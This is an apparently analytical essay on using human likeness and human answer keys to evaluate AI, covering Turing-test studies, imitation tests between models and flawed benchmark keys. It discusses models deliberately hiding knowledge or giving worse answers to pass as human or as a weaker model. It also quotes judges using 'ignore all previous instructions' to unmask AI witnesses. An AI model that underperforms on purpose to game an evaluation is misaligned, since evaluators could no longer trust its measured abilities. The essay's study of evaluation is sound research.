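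Every LLM was told that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and was given useful background such as recent news. Some versions were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. The table gives win rates, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

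| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

These results first appeared in a 2025 preprint. The version PNAS published in May 2026 keeps the headline figures and adds a 15-minute test.

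### What a 73% win rate means

The judge has to pick one of two participants as the human, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person should be picked 50% of the time. LLaMa with the persona comes close with an average of 56%, but its rate was 45% among students and 65% among online workers.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. If they had noticed no difference between it and people, they would have picked it about half the time, so they did notice a difference but misread it. Reversing every verdict would have identified the real person in 73% of these games, almost as often as judges did against ELIZA (77%). GPT-4.5 was therefore nearly as distinguishable from people as ELIZA was, measured by distance from 50%.

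Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never beat people at this game, and that a score above 50% means the experiment was flawed. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem. If two people competed, the one with the more convincing manner would win more often, so a machine can beat most people at this, just as it might at writing poetry. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a slangy 19-year-old. The study didn't include this control, which would be easy to run.

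The reply answers the charge that the experiment was faulty, but it changes what the score means. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the test measures how closely a witness matches the judge's idea of a person, or how much the witness differs from the judge's idea of an AI. Those ideas can be wrong and can change within a few years.

Careless judging doesn't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. If some judges tossed a coin and the rest always recognised ELIZA, ELIZA's 23% would mean that 46% of the verdicts on it were coin tosses. But even that many random verdicts would pull results toward 50%, as they do in GDPval. They could make LLaMa look harder to distinguish from a human than it is, but GPT-4.5's lead would be larger without them.

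### ELIZA, GPT-4o and the persona

Win rates in this study don't rank systems by ability. ELIZA won 23% of its games and GPT-4o won 21%, although GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA matches keywords. That difference in ability makes the pair a good known-groups test, which checks whether a measure separates groups already known to differ. A win was about equally likely from either system, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a win is little evidence of ability. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 36% of its games, which was not significantly better than ELIZA in either participant group.

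The study included ELIZA to check that judges could recognise a weak opponent, and they usually did, as its score was well below 50%. But many of the judges who chose it as the human thought it was too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. A system can therefore score higher by being bad at conversation if judges expect machines to be good at it.

The persona prompt alone raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the pass, because every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same manner into a model without a prompt. Both points are fair, and they support treating the score as a result for the model and prompt together, much as an agent's benchmark score is a result for the model and its harness. But one might also have hoped to test whether the model could work out how to seem human, and the prompt supplied part of the answer.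 In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take.

*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) found an even larger effect. Students read transcripts of conversations with a single witness and decided whether the witness was a person. They judged GPT-4o to be human 30% of the time when its prompt merely told it to persuade the interrogator, and 84% of the time when the prompt asked for informal language with spelling mistakes. They judged the real people to be human 73% of the time.

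### What judges asked and relied on

Turing expected interrogators to ask for sonnets, sums and chess moves. In the three-party study, judges made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% (a game could count in more than one category). The reasons judges gave most often for their verdicts were the witness's style of writing (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%), and some judges cited only a feeling.

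Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models have read so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face that they can easily imitate human answers. This counts only somewhat against French, because asking a stranger about love is not a subcognitive question and an untrained judge with five minutes is not a rigorous examiner.

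One of the reasons that best predicted a correct verdict was that the witness didn't know something an AI would know. To win, a machine must therefore hide some of its knowledge. Turing expected a machine to do this by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In one of his paper's sample exchanges, the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

The conversational Turing test is a poor criterion for an agent benchmark because, on some questions, showing more of the ability being measured lowers the score. A benchmark that agreed perfectly with the test would sometimes have to give an agent a lower score for a correct answer.

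Turing also compared the game to an oral examination, in which the examiner can follow up a suspicious answer. Judges seem to gain little from being able to ask follow-up questions. Rathi and colleagues found that live judges were right 64% of the time and people who only read the transcripts were right 60% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o judged the same transcripts significantly less accurately than people did.

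### Harder versions

Rahimov and colleagues think the test should be improved with longer conversations, experienced judges, payment for correct verdicts, and access to the internet and other AI systems. Their trial compared two set-ups using Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. In the simple set-up, people chatted with one partner for two minutes for a flat fee. In the enhanced one, the judge took a short quiz on the instructions, then faced a person and the model side by side for five minutes, and both the judge and the human witness earned a bonus if the judge was right. Accuracy was higher in the enhanced set-up, at 71% compared with 44% when the model had a persona prompt, and 93% compared with 68% when it didn't.

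The trial changed the time, the format and the pay together, with only 29 to 41 judges per condition, so it can't show which change mattered. The accuracies aren't quite comparable either, because the partner in the simple test was always the model. A judge who answered "AI" every time would have scored 100% on that test, whereas guessing in the enhanced test gives 50%.

The 15-minute test in the PNAS paper is better evidence about whether more time helps judges. Judges could not end the conversation early, and the median conversation had 22 messages instead of 8. GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games with the persona, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. All the participants were online workers, so their results are best compared with those of the online workers in the five-minute study, where LLaMa won 65% and ELIZA 27%. Both win rates were about ten points lower in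 the longer test. Either drop could be due to chance, but the extra time may have helped judges a little. They still did not identify either LLM more often than they would have by guessing.

Rahimov and colleagues also cite a test with no time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. The model and its instructions differed from those in the PNAS study, so the lack of a time limit may not explain the different result. Jones and Bergen suggest trying sessions of an hour or more.

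Longer sessions mainly address Block's worry about prepared answers, because a judge who runs out of small talk has to ask something less predictable. Expert judges would address Block's other complaint, that people are too easily fooled. But it isn't obvious who the experts are. Under both time limits in the PNAS paper, people who said they knew more about LLMs or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting specialists in AI or psychology. They also propose letting judges practise with feedback, which would at least show whether the skill can be learned.

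Better judges would make French's problem worse, because the more someone knows about how machines write, the more easily they can recognise an able machine by a harmless stylistic habit. A harder test makes a system less likely to pass whether or not it has the ability. A pass would then be stronger evidence of ability than it is now, and a failure would be even weaker evidence of inability.

Giving the witnesses tools and real work could bring the test closer to what agent benchmarks measure. Rahimov and colleagues suggest having them build a website or place an online order, possibly against a human expert in the field. This would address the complaint that judges seldom test ability. But the judge would still have to say which website a person made, and might identify the machine because its site is better. GDPval avoids this problem because its experts only choose the better piece of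 work. Other researchers still ask judges to tell human from machine, but replace the conversation with a record of what the agent did in an environment.

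## Imitation tests for agents that act

### Judging movement in a video game

The simplest record of this kind is a video of the agent moving. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021), people and agents steered a character across the map of a commercial video game to one of 16 targets. The human recordings came from seven people who knew the map. The two agents had learned by trial and error, and both reliably reached the target. The "symbolic" agent received only numbers, such as its position and the direction of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image, which Devlin and colleagues expected to make it move more like a person.

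Sixty judges each watched ten pairs of videos and picked the video in each pair that they thought was more likely to show a human player. Half compared people with the hybrid agent and were right 84% of the time, while the other half compared people with the symbolic agent and were right 77% of the time. Both groups also compared the two agents and mostly found the hybrid agent more human-like.

These results don't fit on a single scale of human-likeness. The hybrid agent looked more human than the symbolic one, yet judges could more easily tell it apart from real people. Each judge saw only six human-agent pairs, so this reversal may come from the choice of clips. But the judges' preference for the hybrid agent also varied with what else they watched. It was 78% in the first group and 62% in the second, even though Devlin and colleagues had matched the videos.

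Human judges are too slow to check every new version of an agent, so Devlin and colleagues trained six classifiers to tell human recordings from agents' recordings. The best two were right about 85% of the time on new recordings and agreed with the majority of judges equally often. This agreement is weak evidence that they can predict judges' impressions, because the majority had identified the person in every human-agent pair, and any classifier that found the right answer would agree with them. Pairs of agents are a better test because neither is human, so the classifier can match the judges only by predicting their impression, and all six did poorly on those pairs. A developer could use such a classifier to detect an agent, but not to find out whether the latest version moves more like a person.

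### Following instructions in a playroom

In DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020), people interacted directly with agents in a virtual playroom. One player looks around and types a question or an instruction, such as to put the white robot on the bed, and another player responds. The agents learned from recordings of about 550,000 such episodes between two people. Their training also included an imitation test, in which a second network classified behaviour as an agent's or a person's, and the agents earned a reward when it classified theirs as a person's.

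In the evaluation, raters judged whether the player had done what the instruction asked, not whether it seemed human. The best agent succeeded in 59% of live interactions with people, whereas people succeeded in more than 90% of their interactions with each other.

Abramson and colleagues also trained a network to predict the raters' verdicts. Its predictions explained about 92% of the variation in success rates across many versions of the agent. On single episodes by the best agent, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was only 62%, compared with 50% for guessing and about 90% for additional human raters. The results are compatible because errors on single episodes partly cancel out in an average, and the versions ranged from nearly random to fairly competent. Like the navigation classifiers, the network worked for large differences but was unreliable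 for small ones.

### Models that imitate each other

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, take people out of the game altogether. An agent B talks to an unknown partner. Half the time the partner is a fresh copy of B, and half the time it is another agent, A, with instructions to imitate B. B has to say which. If *p*(A, B) is the probability that B answers correctly, B's advantage over guessing is

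*d*(A, B) = *p*(A, B) − 1/2

A passes against B at threshold ε if *d*(A, B) ≤ ε. With ε = 0, A passes only if B does no better than a coin toss.

The probability *p* is the average of two rates, which are how often B recognises itself and how often it catches A. Three of the measured results show how this works:

| Judge (B) | Imitator (A) | B recognised itself | B caught A | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
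| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 39 | 39 of 40 | 0.08 |

In the first row, *p* is (0.975 + 0)/2, or about 0.49, so GPT-5.4 passes against Opus even at ε = 0. Gemini passes only if ε is at least 0.26. In the third row, GPT-5.4 rejected Opus's imitation in 39 of 40 games, yet its advantage is small because it also rejected most copies of itself. At ε = 0.1, Opus would pass against GPT-5.4 without having imitated it convincingly.

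Passing doesn't rank the models consistently either. At ε = 0, when model A passed against B and B passed against C, A passed against C less than 60% of the time. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore also calculate average scores. A model's distinguishing score, *D*, is its average accuracy as a judge, so guessing gives 0.5. Its fooling score, *F*, is how often other models accept its imitations of them. Its overall Turing score, *T*, is the mean of *D* and *F*. The last column gives each model's rank on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many ordinary benchmarks.

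| Model | *T* | *F* | *D* | Outside rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 8 |
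| Ministral 8B | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 9 |

The two rankings are nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation is 0.83 with Arena, which ranks models by users' votes and covers eight of the nine, and 0.77 with LiveBench, which covers the six strongest. These results are much better than those of Jones and Bergen's conversational test, in which ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o. But the nine models range from a small open one to the best of early 2026, so many measures would rank them in roughly this order. Mitropolsky and colleagues say the agreement doesn't establish that the test measures general intelligence.

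The fooling scores are also not quite comparable, because every model except GPT-5.4 was judged by GPT-5.4, which rejected almost everyone and so caught about 92% of imitators on average. Leaving out the games GPT-5.4 judged would raise Opus's fooling score from 0.72 to 0.82, closing about half of its gap to GPT-5.4.

Model judges asked about mathematics, science, code or facts in 63% of the games that contained any classifiable question, far more often than human judges do. They asked about style or identity in 89%. To find out how much the style and identity questions mattered, Mitropolsky and colleagues told judges to ignore both and test abilities instead. Opus had caught Qwen3 32B in 24 of 25 games and Gemini in 22 of 40. Under the new instructions, it caught Qwen in seven games and Gemini in one of 25. When also told to ask the hardest questions it could check, it caught Qwen in 15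 games and Gemini in five. It caught Ministral 8B, the weakest model, in 24 of 25 games under both sets of instructions. Opus could therefore recognise a large difference in ability from the answers alone, but it had relied heavily on style and identity to catch stronger models.

Removing people makes the test cheap to repeat, and the test has no fixed set of questions that could leak into training data. The judge's questions can also get harder as models improve. A model no longer has to hide its fast arithmetic if the model it imitates is just as fast, but it still has to hide any ability that its target lacks. A strong model imitating a weak one therefore still scores higher by giving worse answers.

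A pass shows that one model can resemble another, provided it knows what the other is like, but it is not evidence about people. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that asks for a password stored in every copy of itself, which no outsider can supply, however able. In a variant of the test, the imitator may first question a copy of its target. This helped Gemini imitate Opus, but it made some other imitations worse, apparently because the imitator exaggerated a few habits it had observed. Although the definition covers any agent that exchanges messages, the experiments used only conversation, so they don't show whether one agent could pass for another while repairing code or booking a flight.

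### Repeating experiments on simulated people

Another way to do without a judge is to compare agents with data on what people did. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) object that a judge's verdict is subjective and doesn't show which human traits are missing, and that every agent needs new judges. Their platform, HUMANSTUDY-BENCH, gives LLM agents the tasks from published psychology and economics experiments and checks whether the same effects appear. One of these is the framing effect, in which people prefer a sure outcome when a choice is worded as a gain and a gamble when it is worded as a loss.

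The platform covers 12 experiments and 45 hypotheses. Liu and colleagues tested ten models, mostly smaller or cheaper ones, with 6,588 simulated participants in each set-up. They described the participants in four ways, from no description to a full life story.

The main measure is the Probability Alignment Score. For each statistical test, Liu and colleagues estimate the probability that the effect is positive, negative or absent, first from the human results (*h*) and then from the agents' results (*a*). The score is the probability that the two agree:

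PAS = *h*₊*a*₊ + *h*₋*a*₋ + *h*₀*a*₀

Suppose the human data give a 90% chance of a positive effect and a 10% chance of no effect, while the agents' data give chances of 20% and 80%. The score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

The best set-up, GPT-5 Nano with life stories, averaged 0.59. In half of the comparisons where people had shown an effect, the simulated participants showed none or the opposite one. On the framing task, for example, they often chose the certain outcome under both wordings. Of the effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size. In one experiment, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves. The typical gap among simulated students was 0.63 points.

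Better descriptions of the participants did not reliably help. Telling a model to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 15. Adding details such as age and occupation raised the average score by 0.034, and life stories added almost nothing more.

The published effect sizes are uncertain. People offer more money when the other player can refuse. The original experiment measured this effect at 1.58 standard deviations, but two later sources cited by Liu and colleagues put it at about 0.4. Simulated people who matched the later figure would count as badly wrong. Overstated published effects can't explain most of the errors, though, because the agents overestimated effects more often than they underestimated them.

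Simulated people can also give answers that are plausible individually but inconsistent with each other. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) surveyed agents on how much they favoured something, such as taxes or a brand of cola, and how open they were to changing their minds. It then had pairs of agents discuss the topic and another LLM rate their agreement from 1 to 5. The broad pattern looked human. In the model the study examined most closely, average agreement fell from 3.76 between agents with the same opinion to 1.90 between those with opposite opinions.

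Closer checks gave strange results. Pairs of agents who both strongly favoured something reached an average agreement of 4.8, but pairs who both strongly disliked it reached only 2.6. Among pairs with opposite opinions, the least open-minded agents agreed the most. Mooney and colleagues ran six such checks on nine small open models. Five models passed one of the two simple checks and seven passed the other, but no more than one model passed any of the four detailed checks.

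The expected patterns came from theories in social psychology, not from people who had gone through the same procedure, so people might fail some of these checks too. The LLM that rated the conversations might also have mistaken approval of the topic for agreement between the speakers, which would explain the low score for shared dislike. Even so, the study gives a good reason to test several answers from the same simulated person together, because a survey that looks right question by question could lack the links between answers that a social scientist wants to study.

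Human likeness is most clearly the right criterion for simulation, because resembling people is the ability being claimed. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than people is a worse simulation of them. The 2024 proposal to use people as the best criterion therefore suits the field it came from, artificial societies. The kind of likeness still has to match the purpose. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, argue that believable dialogue doesn't show that a model makes decisions as people do. They think plausible characters are good enough for a training game. To explain why a society behaves as it does, they would use LLMs only as parts of a model with explicit rules, and check individual decisions as well as overall outcomes. They consider precise forecasts, such as election results, beyond what LLM agents alone can support.

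### Likeness and skill

An agent that acts more like a person can be worse at its tasks. Abramson and colleagues measured how well each version of their playroom agent predicted what a person would do next. Versions trained only to copy recorded actions predicted people better than versions that had also practised with other agents and earned rewards. But the versions that had practised followed instructions better, both on automatically scored tasks and according to human raters. With the rest of the training unchanged, practice raised the success rate from 37% to 47%. A benchmark that scored agents by how closely their actions matched people's would have ranked the less successful of these two versions higher.

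Part of the reason may be that imitation copies faults as well as skill. Abramson and colleagues note that their recordings include spelling mistakes, clumsiness and lapses of attention, and that imitation alone can't separate these from what the players did well. The navigation agents also show that skill and human likeness are separate, since they reliably reached their targets but most judges still recognised them as agents. Human recordings can give an agent a useful starting point, and human raters can judge whether it completed a task, but neither use requires the agent to work as a person would.

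### Likeness and conduct

Some benchmarks test what an agent chooses to do when no answer is clearly correct. For *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) used an LLM to write 200 business dilemmas, which people then checked and revised. In each, a company rule conflicts with a business goal. For example, a large client will leave unless the company builds a custom feature, which its rules forbid. The test taker can follow the rule, break it or pass the decision to a superior. Each dilemma has a plain version and five versions with an added pressure, such as an executive's private permission to break the rule or a bonus for the employee who keeps the client. Seven people with work experience judged each of the resulting 1,200 scenarios, for 8,400 decisions.

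People agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance (0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Kawarada and colleagues concluded that treating the majority's choice as correct would be a mistake, so they instead compared how often people and models chose each option.

In the plain versions, people followed the rule 71.8% of the time and broke it 10.9% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and the open model gpt-oss followed it about as often, at 65% to 71%. When a bonus meant they stood to gain personally, people broke the rule 20.1% of the time, while those three models broke it between 0.6% and 4.0% of the time.

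Kawarada and colleagues also give each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1, but some of these scores are inconsistent with the choice rates they report. Qwen-3 followed the rule in at most 26% of the plain dilemmas and broke it in at least 68%, which would limit its average similarity to people to about 0.73. The results table lists scores between 0.88 and 0.97 for it, so the choice rates are safer to rely on.

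On a test of human likeness, the three models would lose points for resisting the bonus. But the bonus gives the employee, not the company, a reason to break the rule, so a developer who wants a trustworthy agent should prefer the models' behaviour. For predicting what staff will do, a model that gives in about as often as people would be better. The human figures are only a rough guide even for prediction, because they come from Japanese-language scenarios in which nobody could really win a bonus or lose a client.

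The data can still show where models and people differ, so that someone can decide whether the difference is welcome. Under pressure, GPT-5 passed between 54% and 72% of decisions to a superior, up from 31% in the plain versions. Some companies would value that caution and others would find it a nuisance, and the 8,400 human decisions can't show who is right.

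## Where people fail as the standard of truth

Kawarada and colleagues only compared people's choices with models' choices, so they didn't have to name a correct answer. Most benchmarks need an answer key, and people usually write it. If they get an answer wrong, the benchmark marks a test taker's correct response as an error.

### Answer keys that people dispute

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compares the official answers to ten benchmarks with answers from the public. Eight of the benchmarks come from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and cover topics such as irony, moral judgment and social situations. The other two test theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. None requires specialist knowledge, and each question has a single official answer.

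The researchers drew 30 questions from each benchmark and recruited 240 people online. Each person answered the questions from one benchmark, so about 24 people answered each question. They moved a slider between 1 and 100 to show how much they agreed with an option, instead of picking one.

On average, 63.5% of people agreed with the official answer, but on 80 of the 300 questions (26.7%), fewer than half did. For example, the official label for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is unsupportive, but most participants rated it as more supportive than not. Another question asks why Jan, who feared there was a robber, searched the house. Officially, "Jan was afraid of criminals" is a correct answer and "Jan wanted to be safe" is an incorrect one, although most participants found both very likely.

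A revised version of the paper covers nine of the benchmarks. Agreement ranged from 88% on simple ethical questions to 45% on telling supportive language from unsupportive. The paper calls that 45% worse than chance, but this seems to be a mistake, because the task has three possible answers and chance is therefore 33% by the paper's own rule.

This doesn't show that a quarter of the official answers are wrong. With 24 people per question, an answer that 55% of the public accepts still has about a one-in-four chance of falling below half in the sample. Some participants will also have misread a question, and some questions may have no single right answer. In the revised version, people also rated their confidence, and on some irony questions they split between the two ends of the scale, with both groups confident in their answers. Ying and colleagues add that people may draw different conclusions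 from the same facts or understand the question differently. If they understand it differently, the question is at fault, and their disagreement is weak evidence about human judgment.

How to repair such a benchmark depends on what its developer claims. If the developer claims that a model has human-like social judgment, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing its answers with the full range of human answers and how common each one is. Someone who always gave the public's most common answer would match only somewhat more than 73% of the official answers in their sample, so a model that scored 95% would agree more with whoever wrote the answer key than with people in general. But if a question has a factual answer, the most common human answer can't be the standard, because most people may be wrong.

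### What a wrong key does to a score

Let *w* be the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, *a* the test taker's accuracy on the other questions, and *b* how often the test taker gives the same wrong answer as the key. The score is

*S* = (1 − *w*)*a* + *wb*

A perfect test taker has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and so scores 1 − *w*. If 10 of 100 questions have wrong answer keys, someone who answers every question correctly scores 90%.

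Now suppose an agent scores 94%. Even if it got all 90 sound questions right, it must have matched the key on at least four of the ten wrong ones. It can't have done that by knowing the subject, but it may have seen the key during training, learned the same mistake from the same textbook, or guessed what the question's writer had in mind. It's also possible that the audit was mistaken and fewer than ten keys are wrong. The 31 nearly impossible SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are a real example of this.

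Wrong answer keys can also change the order of test takers who score below the maximum possible with correct answers. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 keys are wrong. An agent that gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right and never matches a wrong key scores 85.5%. One that gets 90% of them right and matches six wrong keys scores 87%, so a leaderboard would rank it higher. In a known-groups test, wrong keys bring experts' scores closer to novices' scores, since experts are most likely to lose points for correct answers.

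### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions written by specialists around the world. It tests question answering more than action, but it shows how hard it is to write a reliable answer key near the limit of expert knowledge. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the paper that presents HLE, describes every question as having a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

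In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, several frontier models attempted it eight times, and internal experts made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, and the internal experts chose or combined them, which produced another 1,143 usable questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain because settling them would take unusual assumptions, outside authorities or expertise that the reviewers lacked.

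The figure of 1,143 isn't a count of wrong answers, because ten of the 19 kinds of fault that Zhai and colleagues recorded concern the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. The change in scores is a better guide. The corrections raised the scores of eight leading models by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, and both scores cover the same set, they make up between 18% (7/40) and 33% (10/30) of the exam. A perfect test taker who missed all of them would score between 67% and 82% on the original, so a score in that range is hard to interpret.

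The correction has its own weakness, because reviewers had more reason to recheck a question when models disagreed with the answer key than when a model shared the key's mistake. Corrections found this way will tend to raise models' scores. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' answers only as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, which should limit the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

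The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since published a cleaned set called HLE-Diamond. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, it has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, which the makers refined with help from research communities. The firm warns that HLE-Diamond results aren't comparable with its own earlier results, which came from the 2,158 questions without images. A model's higher score on HLE-Diamond could come from greater ability, better answer keys or a different choice of questions. Running the same model on the old and new versions of the same questions would isolate the effect of the keys.

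### Anthropocentric bias

Even a flawless answer key doesn't settle how to compare people with machines. Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* criticises treating an unfamiliar method as a lack of ability. It also describes "auxiliary oversight", the mistake of concluding that a model lacks an ability when something incidental to the task is holding it back. GPT-5.6 Sol's early results on ARC-AGI-3 are a clear example, because the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move.

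Millière and Rathkopf conclude that a success or a failure is only provisional evidence, because a model can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They think the most direct check is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations that produce a model's output. If the model represents the right answer internally but loses it while formatting the reply, the failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. This check doesn't depend on how people do the task, but researchers can still project a human method onto the model if they find a pattern inside it that looks like a familiar human concept but contributes nothing to what the model does.

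The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of faulting animals or machines because they fall short of an exaggerated idea of human performance. Anyone who takes the 100% for humans on ARC-AGI-3 as a typical person's score makes this mistake. So does a developer who treats a social-reasoning benchmark's answer key as the human level when a third of people disagree with it.

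Buckner's point is a reason to collect more human data, since measuring people is the obvious way to correct an exaggerated idea of them. But human data doesn't help with auxiliary oversight, because it can't show what is holding a model back.

### Tests made for people

Sühr and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. Developers calibrate a psychological test on a particular population, and its scores have meaning relative to that population. An IQ of 130, for instance, means that someone did better than about 98% of people of the same age. It has no definite meaning for a system that was never part of the population. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to read such scores as evidence of human-like traits in an LLM, and they want tests designed and validated for AI from the start.

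In the well-known Sally-Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Psychologists use the test to find out when children begin to understand that others can hold false beliefs. Ying and colleagues object to using it alone to measure theory of mind in models. The test items are probably in the training data, a model may pass by being good with language, and a review found 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind. A child's success is informative because psychologists know a good deal about what else a child of that age can do, but they have no such background knowledge about a new model.

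François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) adds that developers can look at the tasks in human intelligence tests, work out a general solution, and write it into a program. ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s, was built in something like this way. Psychologists can learn from a short test because people who are good at one kind of puzzle tend to be good at many other things, but this doesn't hold for a program written to solve that puzzle.

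Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) make a milder case in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. They list the use of benchmarks meant for humans among five assumptions that may hold research back, but accept that human terms are often useful for describing LLMs.

These objections are persuasive against borrowed tests and against norms computed on people. They are much weaker against using people to decide what counts as success. Many of the abilities that agent benchmarks claim to measure are defined by human work, and nobody could say what good bookkeeping is without referring to what bookkeepers and their clients need. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark that its developer built with maintainers of open-source projects, measures whether a change is good enough for a maintainer to merge. It is a test for AI, with a language model applying the criteria, but the criteria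 come from people. (They are not perfectly consistent people, since maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human patches they reviewed.)

The legal-software company Harvey asked human experts to choose between pairs of otherwise thorough answers to legal tasks. It found that fabricated content was one of the main things that decided their choice, which nobody could have learned by studying models alone. As a result, a new version of the benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey scores a task zero if the answer contains a serious fabrication, however much of the rest is right.

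A test designed for AI can still need human results to show that its tasks are fair and its scores are meaningful. Chollet, for example, rejected human intelligence tests and designed new puzzles for AI, which the ARC Prize Foundation then tried on people.

### Tasks that few or no people can do

A human reference is harder to find once agents outperform the people available for testing. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly every ARC-AGI-3 level, and some benchmarks are now difficult even for specialists.

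For some tasks, almost anyone can still serve as the standard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they were consistently right across a family only 85.8% of the time. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

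The simplest way to check that a task is fair is to confirm that one competent person has done it, but evaluators lose this check on the hardest tasks. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so having outsiders solve them all from scratch would be extremely expensive. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, errors that the expert vetting had evidently missed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the June update, which addressed errors in 42% of problems.

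Epoch AI found the errors by having a model flag possible faults, which people then reviewed. Someone who would have missed a mistake in a long calculation can often confirm it once a model has pointed to the line. People can therefore remain useful as judges for some time after they can no longer compete with models at solving the problems, at least where errors are easy to recognise.

Evaluators also lose their scale of difficulty where people fail. METR can't measure the length of a task that nobody completes. Evaluators can instead rank tasks by which models solve them, but broken tasks then tend to rank among the hardest. CritPt v2, a physics benchmark, has 70 problems, and its hard subset leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. If four of the 70 had wrong answers in the key, so that the models never solved them consistently, those four would make up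 5.7% of the full set but 10% of the hard subset. Stricter selection would increase this share further, and there are no human successes to show which of the remaining problems are sound.

Scores on GDPval-AA similarly lose their human reference point. The judges are also models, and Artificial Analysis fixes the Elo scale by assigning DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points, so every other rating is relative to that model's work.

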